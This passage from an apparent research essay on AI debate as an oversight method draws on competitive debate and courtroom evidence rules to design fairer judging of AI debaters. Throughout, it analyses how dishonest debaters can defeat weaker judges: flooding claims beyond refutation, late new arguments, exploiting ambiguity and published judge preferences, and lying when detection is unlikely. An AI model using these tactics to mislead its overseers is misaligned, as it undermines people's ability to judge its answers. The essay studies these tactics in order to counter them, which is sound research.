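### Refutation under a word budget

Honest debaters may also need more words than dishonest ones. Suppose each side has 150 words, a false claim takes 15 words, and refuting it takes 50. The dishonest side can make ten claims, and the honest side can answer only three, which leaves seven unanswered and no words for its own case.

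A larger cap doesn't help. If a claim takes $c$ words and a refutation takes $r$, the share of claims that the honest side can answer is

$$\frac{W/r}{W/c}=\frac{c}{r},$$

whatever the cap $W$ is. Here that share is 30%. With 300 words each, the dishonest side makes 20 claims and the honest side answers six.

Suppose each unanswered claim has a 20% chance of convincing the judge, one convincing claim is enough to win, and refuted claims never convince the judge. The table compares verdicts under several rules.

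| Rule | Claims made | Answered | Unanswered | Dishonest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words each | 10 | 3 | 7 | 79% |
| 300 words each | 20 | 6 | 14 | 96% |
| 150 words each, then 150 more for rebuttal only | 10 | 6 | 4 | 59% |
| 150 words each, then 350 more for rebuttal only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| One claim contested, and the loser loses the debate | 10 | 1 | 0 in dispute | 0% |

Extra words help the honest side only if the rules forbid new claims in the rebuttal. Otherwise, the dishonest side can use its own extra words to make ten more claims, which gives the result in the second row. Even if new claims are forbidden, it could use those words to defend its original claims, and the honest side might need to answer again.

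If the debaters contest only one claim, the honest debater no longer has a disadvantage in length. It can use 50 words to refute the claim and the other 100 for background, which is enough to fit the kitchen-scale analogy twice. The outcome then depends on who picks the claim. A dishonest debater would pick one that is true but proves little, while an honest debater would pick the weakest, if it could tell which that was.

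*Debate update* describes how an honest debater can lose even with a correct argument. The argument is long, and a few errors would invalidate it. The dishonest debater says such errors exist but that it can't find them. The honest debater may know that a capable opponent would have found an error if there were one. But its reason may be an intuition built up from many examples, which it can't convey to the judge. A short contest over one claim excludes that kind of knowledge. Short claims can also be ambiguous, and dishonest debaters exploited this in OpenAI's 250-character debates.

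The example is probably too pessimistic about judges. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges tended to turn against debaters they caught lying. If three exposed falsehoods lower the chance that each remaining claim convinces the judge from 20% to 5%, the dishonest side wins 30% of the time instead of 79%. A careful dishonest debater could respond by mixing a few false claims with many true but irrelevant ones.

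Extra words for rebuttal probably help most when the judge can't check claims alone, as with DeepMind's weakened judge. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to keep their human judges' attention. That leaves room for only two 50-word refutations per turn, yet the judges' accuracy still rose by 16 points. The experiment didn't test longer turns, so it can't show how much more the judges might have learned from them.

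### How to measure the loss

Researchers could measure $h$ and $d$ by running the same debates with and without each device. For analogy, they would run each question four times, with analogies used by both sides, only the honest side, only the dishonest side, or neither. Compared with the debate where neither side uses analogies, $h$ is the rise in the log-odds of a correct verdict when only the honest side uses them, and $d$ is the drop when only the dishonest side does. The difference between the debates where both sides use analogies and where neither does shows what a ban would do, including any effect of one side's analogies on the other's.

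Debaters would have to write each version from scratch with the same word limit, because deleting an analogy from a finished transcript would shorten the argument, and the opponent's replies might still refer to the analogy. In a second round, developers would train debaters under each rule, because a dishonest debater that can't use analogies may fill the space with something more harmful.

After the verdict, judges should answer a related question that the debate didn't cover, such as what happens when the ice contains an iron spike. This would show whether a rhetorical device had taught them something or only persuaded them. Judges who read the kitchen-scale analogy might do well on the ice cube question but badly on the spike question.

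The experiment would need about 1,470 independent verdicts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%. With three versions that each ban one device and a fourth that allows all three, that comes to about 5,900 verdicts. Carro and colleagues had only 507 human participants in all their experiments together. Model judges could supply 5,900 verdicts cheaply, but the results might not hold for people.

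## What competitive debate shows about rules and judges

Nobody has run that experiment, but school and university debaters have adapted to rules about speaking for decades, and organisers have changed the rules in response. Successive teams of judges at the world universities championship wrote increasingly detailed guidelines. WUDC (2023) merged these into one manual, which by its own account has dozens of authors.

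Results from competitive debate show which tactics win under which rules, but not whether the winners were right. Competitors argue for whichever side they are given, and most motions concern policies or values with no established correct answer.

### Five formats

Three of the main debate formats are American. In policy debate, two pairs argue over a proposed change in policy. Lincoln-Douglas is a one-on-one debate about values, and in Public Forum two pairs debate a current question. British Parliamentary, the format used by universities, has two teams on each side, and each team competes against the other three. World Schools, used at the international school championships, has teams of three.

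| Format | Speaking time per team | How style counts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 26 minutes | Separate speaker points, which don't decide the winner |
| Lincoln-Douglas | 13 minutes | As in policy |
| Public Forum | 13 minutes | As in policy |
| British Parliamentary | 14 minutes | Part of one overall judgment of persuasiveness |
| World Schools | 28 minutes | 40% of the marks |

In the American formats a judge can vote for the worse speaker, but this is harder in World Schools debate, where marks for style help decide the winner. *Norms in World Schools Debate* gives 40% of the marks to content, 40% to style and 20% to strategy, and the team with the higher total wins. Suppose two teams earn equal marks for strategy. If the first averages 28 out of 40 for both content and style, and the second averages 27 for content and 30 for style, the second wins with the weaker content. The World Schools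 Debating Championships' *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025) require an odd-numbered panel of at least three judges and count only their votes, not their marks, so one judge's enthusiasm for a speaker can't outweigh two judges who disagree.

### Speaking faster than anyone can answer

Policy debate judges take notes in columns, one per speech, and write each reply beside the argument it answers. They call this record the flow. If the next column is blank beside an argument, the other side has "dropped" it, and many judges treat it as conceded.

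This gives debaters a reason to make more arguments than their opponents can answer. Policy debaters learned to speak at well over twice the speed of conversation, a practice called spreading. The order of speeches makes spreading more effective. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026), the negative team gives an eight-minute speech and, after a short cross-examination, a five-minute one. The affirmative team then has five minutes to answer both.

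Suppose it takes 20 seconds to make an argument and 20 seconds to answer one. The negative team can make 39 arguments in its 13 minutes, and the affirmative can answer 15 of them, so 24 go unanswered. Like raising a word cap, doubling both teams' speed widens the gap, in this case to 48. Real gaps are smaller because debaters answer similar arguments together and the negative team spends some of its time developing earlier points, but a slower team still falls further behind.

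There is a good reason to count unanswered arguments, since, as Michael and colleagues suggested, a claim gains credibility when an opponent could have refuted it and didn't. Let $s$ be the chance that an opponent leaves a sound argument unanswered, and $u$ the chance that it leaves an unsound one unanswered. Silence then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by

$$\frac{s}{u}.$$

If an opponent with plenty of time ignores half of the sound arguments and a tenth of the unsound ones, silence multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by five. If the opponent has time to answer only 15 of 39 arguments and picks them without regard to soundness, $s$ and $u$ are equal and silence leaves the odds unchanged. Spreading therefore removes the evidence that the rule about dropped arguments relies on, even though the rule still rewards spreading.

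### How organisers and judges responded

One response was to create formats that ordinary people could judge. American organisers introduced Lincoln-Douglas around 1980 and Public Forum in 2002, partly as alternatives to fast, technical policy debate. No Public Forum speech lasts more than four minutes, the teams alternate, and neither may propose a detailed plan. Lincoln-Douglas also shortened the speeches, but at national tournaments many of its debaters later adopted policy debate's speed, because experienced judges could follow it and still rewarded the same things.

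Debaters have to speak slowly enough for a lay judge to follow, because an argument the judge misses doesn't count. A model judge can read any transcript that fits in its context window, so AI debate needs a word cap to impose a similar limit. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained without a cap developed their own version of the policy debaters' tactic.

A second response was to regulate evidence. In the American formats, a debater must say the author's last name and the year aloud, and show the source to an opponent who asks. A copy of the page with the pages before and after it is one acceptable form. Debaters may skip words when they read a passage aloud, but the written text must include the skipped words and mark the parts they read. The National Speech & Debate Association considers adding or deleting words to be distortion if it significantly changes the author's conclusion,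 such as deleting "not". Debaters who paraphrase must meet the same standard of accuracy as if they had read the whole text, and must highlight the lines they paraphrased.

These rules require more than checking that a quote matches its source. The program that Khan and colleagues used would catch a deleted "not", but it did not show the judge the surrounding text. AI debates with a source text could attach the neighbouring paragraphs to each quotation, though this would add reading time. A trusted paraphraser could also follow the debaters' rule by marking the lines it rewrote and making the original argument available to the opponent.

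Many American judges publish a statement of their preferences, called a paradigm, on Tabroom, a website that tournaments use to run their events. A judge might write that very fast speech (spreading) is unwelcome, or that a dropped argument still needs a reason behind it. Debaters read these statements and adjust, so a judge can discourage spreading without a change in the rules. But debaters also learn what the judge is likely to reward. The agents that learned to select quotations in 2019 were most convincing to the judge model they had trained with, so publishing an AI judge's preferences could help debaters exploit it.

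Limits on new arguments address the advantage of speaking last. In policy debate, the early speeches are "constructive" and the later ones are rebuttals. By convention, a rebuttal may develop an existing argument but not introduce a new one, and judges ignore any new arguments. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critics first called a solution correct, then condemned it in the last turn. They would gain little from this if the judge applied the convention. But the judge would have to tell a new argument from a development of an old one, and debaters have an incentive to blur the difference.

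### Judges who bring no views

Most debate judges are expected not to intervene, which means deciding on the arguments the debaters made without adding their own. Some American judges call this *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate". In a briefing for World Schools judges, the National Speech & Debate Association tells them not to "step in" or read things into the debate, and to judge as an average intelligent voter would.

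The norm protects debaters who defend unpopular positions. It also lets both sides know which arguments they need to answer. If judges could use a rebuttal that nobody had made, debaters would have to prepare for everything the judge might think of. The norm is also attractive for AI debate because a judge who knows less than the debaters may hold on to mistaken views, as some of the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested seemed to do.

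Debaters can exploit the norm by making a claim so odd that the opponent has prepared no answer. If the claim goes unanswered, a strict judge has to accept it, even knowing it is false. Suppose the dishonest debater in the ice cube debate adds that meltwater takes up more room than the ice it came from. This is false because water expands when it freezes, as any judge who has frozen a full bottle of it knows. But if the honest debater uses all its words on "displaces", a strict judge must still count the claim against that debater.

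This may be acceptable in a tournament for the sake of fairness to the competitors, but someone who uses a debate to find the right answer has no reason to accept it. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when judges tested the critic's objections and failed when judges summarized them as testimony. A rule against intervention could encourage summarizing instead of testing. A better rule for AI judges would probably let them reject a claim they can check and find false, but stop them from rejecting one merely because it seems unlikely.

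### Attack and defence

Policy debaters distinguish offence, a reason to vote for one's own side, from defence, which only weakens the opponent's reasons. A team that offers nothing but defence can leave the judge without any reason to prefer it. Defence also rarely reduces an argument to nothing. Suppose a plan would certainly produce a benefit worth 5 units, and the other team argues that it risks a catastrophe worth −1,000. Even if good defence cuts the probability to 1%, the expected harm is

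$$0.01\times 1000=10,$$

which outweighs the benefit. This way of counting rewards debaters for linking ordinary policies to disasters such as nuclear war.

The distinction between offence and defence matters in AI debate only when a question has more than two possible answers. If there are two, every successful attack on one supports the other, so defence is as good as offence. The ice cube question has three, since the level might rise, fall or stay the same. An honest debater who refutes "rises" has not ruled out "falls", and still has to explain how the weight of the water determines the level.

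A proposer faces a different imbalance, because it has to survive every attack. If the critic makes ten attacks and the proposer has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it survives them all only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time. The 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues limited this imbalance by letting the debate continue on only one challenged objection, much as a policy debate team chooses a few arguments for its last speech.

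### Model judges of competitive debates

In *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), the larger model judges mostly ranked single speeches in a similar order to people but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. The study had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches, each of which 15 people had already rated from 1 to 5. Qwen-72B gave speeches by expert human debaters about 4, as the human raters had, but gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human score.

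The best judges then preferred new speeches by GPT-4.1 to those of the human experts. Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the new speeches, so the judges might have preferred them because they were better or because they were written by a modern model. In its written reasons, one judge most often praised the GPT-4.1 speeches for being coherent and clear. Polish has the most influence when no opponent replies, as was the case for all of these speeches.

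Whole debates were harder for models to judge. *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) transcribed 22 British Parliamentary debates from the knockout rounds of major competitions and asked models which team had won. GPT-4, then a leading model, judged each debate three times. In 56 of its 66 verdicts it chose the team that speaks last, and in the other ten the team that speaks second to last. It never chose the opening opposition, which had won or shared the win in 16 of the 22 debates.

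GPT-4 was right 34.85% of the time. Sixteen of the debates had two winning teams and either counted as correct, so random guessing would score about 43%. Liang and colleagues also built a system that used a weaker model to analyse the debate speech by speech, with separate notes on argument, evidence, language and clash. It scored 51.52%, only modestly better than guessing, while always naming the opening opposition would have scored 73%.

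The researchers suspect that GPT-4 preferred the last team because that team could refute the others without being refuted. If so, the model was treating arguments that came too late for a reply as if the opponents had dropped them. A human judge who follows the flow would distinguish between the two. Newer models may too, since the order of two short answers barely affected the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested in 2026. However, a debate of eight speeches is a harder test.

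The same study collected 100 online debates in which voters scored arguments, sources and language separately. Voters called a tie on language in about two thirds of the debates but on arguments in only 11, so the arguments decided most results. People can apparently limit the influence of style when they score it separately, although style may still have affected their scores for the arguments.

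In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) gave model judges the norms of competitive debate. Ten models held 60 debates on six motions adapted from World Schools topics. Debaters had to quote an opponent's claim before answering it. They were told that dropped arguments counted as conceded, that late replies to early arguments would be discounted, and that the judge would ignore rhetoric.

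The judge's prompt told it to disregard "presentation style, speaking quality, rhetorical flourishes", to use no outside knowledge and to introduce no arguments of its own. Its rule on dropped arguments was less strict than the one the debaters had been given. The judge had to assess a dropped argument's strength as if someone had answered it, then decide how much the lack of an answer mattered. That would protect a debater who ignored a silly claim. The judge also had to assess whether each cited source was generally considered reliable, which it could hardly do without outside knowledge.

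Six judges, two copies each of three models, read every debate. They were unanimous in only 38.3% of the 60 debates and split three to three in seven. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, although each model argued for and against about equally often. In each round, both sides wrote their speeches without seeing the other's, so the opposition had no extra chance to reply. One possible cause is that the judge's prompt lists the opposition's speech second in every round. Another is that most motions proposed a specific change, which gives the opposing side more to attack.

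Prasad and Nguyen did not rely on these verdicts for their main findings, because they had no human experts to check them against and the same judge could give different verdicts on the same debate. They also never ran the prompt without the instruction to ignore presentation, so the experiment can't show whether the judges obeyed it. Their main finding was that the debaters' private estimates of their chance of winning, made after each speech, rose on average from 72.9% to 83.3% over the debate, although the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. Policy debaters handle a large number of arguments by conceding the ones they are losing and defending the rest, and a debater this confident will have trouble choosing which to concede.

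## What courtroom rules show about limiting advocacy

Debate tournaments ask judges to ignore some of what they hear. In a jury trial, the judge can even keep some material from the jury entirely. Lawyers have worked under these limits for centuries, and since the 1950s researchers have tested what happens when jurors hear forbidden material anyway.

### The Areopagus rule

Early in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle complains that other writers on public speaking mostly teach ways to arouse pity, anger and prejudice, which have nothing to do with the facts of a case. He reports that some courts, including the Areopagus, an old Athenian court that tried homicides, forbade speakers to stray outside the matter at issue. He approves, and says that moving a judge to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He thinks a litigant should show only whether the alleged act happened.

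He also explained why courts needed the rule more than political assemblies did. Citizens voting on a policy are deciding matters that affect them, so they guard against irrelevant talk. Jurors decide other people's affairs and may side with whichever speaker pleases them. The judge of an AI debate is in the jurors' position, since a wrong verdict usually doesn't affect it.

Aristotle wanted laws to settle as much as possible in advance, partly because legislators write general rules, while jurors judge particular people they may like or hate. The same reasoning supports fixing a debate format before anyone knows which side it will help. Aristotle also believed that truth is normally easier to prove than falsehood, and he wanted speakers to learn to argue both sides so they could answer an unfair opponent.

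### What American judges keep from juries

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts, and most states have modelled their own rules on them. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Courts exclude irrelevant evidence, much as the Areopagus did. The rules that are harder to apply concern relevant evidence that might mislead.

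Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Because of the word "substantially", the jury sees evidence whose value and danger are about equal. Evidence that damages one side is unfairly prejudicial only if it tempts jurors to decide on an improper basis, such as disgust.

In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court applied this rule in a way that resembles neutral rewriting. Prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with possessing a gun after a serious conviction. He offered to admit that he had such a conviction, so that jurors would not learn it was for a violent assault. The Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the offer, because the bland admission proved the same point. It added that prosecutors may usually refuse such offers and prove their case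 with vivid evidence, since an abstract account can leave jurors puzzled by the gaps. Old Chief's case was an exception because his earlier conviction was not part of the story of the later crime.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Judges exclude it, with many exceptions, largely because the jury can't watch the speaker answer an opponent's questions. The cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues devised for AI debates serves a similar purpose.

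Lawyers usually may not ask their own witnesses leading questions (questions that suggest the answer), but they may ask the other side's witnesses such questions. "The light was red, wasn't it?" is risky when the witness wants to help the questioner and much less risky when the witness has a motive to resist. A filter that looks only at wording would miss this difference, because the sentence is the same in both cases.

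Expert testimony is the closest parallel to AI debate, because jurors must weigh claims they cannot check. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to examine whether an expert's method is reliable. Judges may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. Rule 702 now requires the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's standards. Chief Justice Rehnquist worried that the decision would turn judges into "amateur scientists". The majority still expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to challenge shaky but admissible testimony.

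In practice this filter rarely keeps evidence out. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Verdict Is In* describes a review of the psychological tests that experts rely on in court. Only 40% of the tests had generally favourable reviews in the professional literature. Lawyers challenged such evidence in about 5% of the cases, and a third of the challenges succeeded, so judges rejected it in roughly one case in 60. Trial judges mostly wait for an objection, so the filter depends on opposing lawyers to challenge weak evidence.

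### Limits on closing argument

Lawyers have much more freedom in closing arguments, where they may use metaphor, narrative and indignation. But they may not rely on facts that are not in evidence, tell jurors they personally believe a witness, or appeal to prejudice. Most American courts also forbid "golden rule" arguments, which ask jurors to put themselves in a party's place, for instance by awarding what they would want for the same injury. Some courts apply the ban only to arguments about damages.

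These limits would still allow much of the dishonest ice cube argument. A lawyer could compare the trapped air to a life jacket and say that the evidence leaves no room for doubt, but could not say "I personally have no doubt". The rules mostly target appeals that give jurors a reason to stop weighing the evidence.

A ban on emotional appeals might help the people it restrains. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement in which the defendant sought sympathy, justified the act or expressed remorse. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. With the statement, 15 of the 20 models were harsher on average, though no model moved by more than 0.6 on a 15-point severity scale. The cases had no correct verdicts, and the statements added the defendant's account of events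 as well as emotion. Still, the harsher verdicts are consistent with the 2026 finding that model judges marked down correct answers written in an emotional tone.

### The gatekeeper and the fact-finder

In a jury trial, the judge reviews disputed material, often while the jury is out of the room, and decides whether jurors may consider it. The jury then decides what happened. The judge can therefore examine misleading material without that material biasing the verdict, and does not have to decide who is right.

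An AI debate could divide the work the same way, using a program to match quotations, a second model to strike out irrelevant passages, or a trusted paraphraser. Courts, however, mostly remove whole items and leave the rest in the advocate's words. They do not rewrite a lawyer's closing speech before the jury hears it, for example. The bland admission in *Old Chief* is an exception, but the defendant himself had proposed it in place of the vivid fact.

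Courts also have protections outside the filter. Witnesses testify under oath and can go to prison for lying. Lawyers who knowingly present false evidence can lose their licences. An AI debater under training risks only reward. Suppose a lie gains $g$ in reward if nobody catches it, costs a penalty $F$ if someone does, and has a probability $c$ of being caught. Lying stops paying when

$$F>\frac{1-c}{c}\,g.$$

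If the judge catches 5% of lies, the penalty has to be 19 times the gain to deter lying. A small penalty is enough for invented quotations because a program can catch nearly all of them, but no such program exists for misleading inferences.

A party who loses in court can also appeal, and the higher court can review a ruling because the trial record contains the objection and the judge's decision. In an AI debate, a filter's mistake could go unnoticed unless developers keep the original text and let debaters contest the change.

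Developers can correct a breach of the rules more easily than courts can. Jurors sometimes hear inadmissible evidence because a witness blurts it out or a lawyer asks an improper question. The judge can declare a mistrial and start again with new jurors, but this is so expensive that judges usually tell the jury to disregard what it heard. Developers can delete the improper passage and give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model judge.

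### Telling jurors to disregard what they heard

Judges have doubted that such instructions work. Justice Robert Jackson called the idea that they cure prejudice "unmitigated fiction", and Judge Learned Hand said they required a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and a small effect remained even when the judge told jurors to ignore it. Instructions worked better when the judge gave a reason that bore on the truth, such as that the evidence was unreliable, than when the judge gave no reason or said only that the evidence was obtained illegally. A general reminder at the end of the trial also seemed to help.

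*Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) argues that lawyers and psychologists have read the research on evidentiary instructions too pessimistically. It lists 33 published experiments in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. In the earliest, jurors who were told to disregard a defendant's insurance awarded more damages than jurors who heard about it without objection. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* suggests that this can happen because an objection shows jurors that the lawyer is worried about the testimony, which makes it seem more important.

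Many of the experiments had flaws that made instructions look weaker than they are. Some compared instructed jurors only with people who had never heard the evidence, which tests whether an instruction works perfectly, not whether it works at all. In one, the judge told jurors to use an earlier conviction only to help identify the robber, which allowed the inference the instruction was supposed to prevent. Most did not let jurors deliberate, although jurors in groups often remind one another to set forbidden evidence aside. Sklansky also rejects the argument that instructions are futile under the story model, on which jurors fit evidence into a narrative, because jurors can first decide what counts as evidence and then build a story from it.

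A later experiment included the control that Sklansky found missing. *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) had 1,432 Americans judge versions of an ambiguous case, most of which involved $5,200 stolen from an employer's safe. Some participants also heard about an illegally recorded phone call in which the defendant admitted the theft. The table converts the reported odds into conviction rates.

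| What participants heard | Found guilty |
|---|---|
| No recorded confession | 56% |
| Confession, no instruction | 94% |
| Confession, told to disregard it | 82% |
| Confession, told it violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% |
| Confession, told that ignoring it is hard and takes effort | 75% |
| Confession, offered $0.50 to match the majority who never heard it | 75% |

The instructions removed between a third and a half of the effect. With 88 people per instruction, the differences among the four could be due to chance. A recorded confession is strong evidence that a person trying to find the truth would use, so the experiment shows how hard it is to ignore something informative, which is a different task from ignoring rhetoric. In one of the experiments in Sklansky's list, jurors disregarded a wiretap when told it was unreliable, but did so less consistently when told it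 was illegal.

Engel and colleagues had expected an earlier conviction to bias people too. They tried five versions, some involving theft from the same workplace, and none raised the conviction rate significantly. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) also found no significant effect of an old conviction among 624 people judging a shooting in a bar. The study tested a package meant to strengthen the judge's instruction. Jurors promised beforehand to disregard inadmissible evidence and wrote advice for future jurors, the judge explained why old convictions are weak evidence, and the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives. The odds of conviction were 1.47 times as high with the instruction alone as with the package, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.049). Because the old conviction had no detectable effect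 to begin with, the study provides little evidence on whether the package removes bias.

Model judges also have trouble disregarding information when told to. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges moved towards earlier scores shown beside an answer, even when instructed to disregard them. In tests by Khan and colleagues, some judges trusted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Deliberation might help models less than it helps people, since Carro and colleagues found that identical judges tended to follow the majority.

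The Supreme Court does not trust jury instructions to cure the harm from coerced confessions, or from some statements in which one defendant incriminates another who cannot cross-examine the speaker. Developers could likewise use instructions only for material that no program can identify and delete.

### Does exclusion make verdicts less accurate?

In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that courts should hear all relevant evidence unless doing so would cause too much delay, expense or distress, because to exclude evidence is to exclude justice. English courts of his time barred anyone with a financial interest in a case from testifying, for fear that they would lie. Bentham replied that jurors could take the motive into account, and that judges should warn them about weak evidence instead of hiding it. Parliament began to repeal those bans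 in 1843.

The philosopher Larry Laudan made the related argument in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006) that many modern American rules keep relevant evidence from jurors and so make mistaken verdicts more likely. The results on earlier convictions give this view some support. Engel and colleagues conclude that banning evidence of them isn't necessary for accurate verdicts, though a ban may still be worth having for fairness.

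The usual reply to Bentham is that jurors may give some evidence too much weight. Suppose one item of evidence points to the right side 60% of the time, and the rest of the evidence, independently, does so 70% of the time. A good juror follows the rest when the two disagree, and is right 70% of the time overall. A juror who finds the item irresistible always follows it and is right 60% of the time, so excluding it raises that juror's accuracy by ten points. But if the item points to the right side 80% of the time, excluding it lowers a good juror's accuracy by ten points. Bentham's argument therefore depends on jurors weighing evidence well, while excluding evidence to correct their errors requires a gatekeeper who knows which items they will misjudge.

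Excluding evidence can also change what evidence advocates present. A lawyer who can't repeat what a bystander said has a reason to call the bystander as a witness, and the other side can then question them. If a debate has a source text, a rule against unsourced claims could likewise push AI debaters to look for quotations.

Courts exclude some evidence for reasons other than accuracy. Judges keep out illegal recordings mainly to discourage illegal searches, even when the recordings are reliable. A developer who only wants the right answer has no reason to copy those rules. The rules worth considering are those meant to prevent error, which are also the ones that require the gatekeeper to understand the argument.

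A gatekeeper weaker than the debaters may not recognize which points are relevant. In the debate about the water pipes, the honest side's best point was that the other argument implied a perpetual motion machine, and a weak gatekeeper might strike that out as irrelevant. American courts deal with this problem by letting a lawyer explain to the judge, away from the jury, what the excluded evidence would have shown. An AI debater could explain its point to the gatekeeper in the same way, but it would then have to persuade the gatekeeper as well as the judge.
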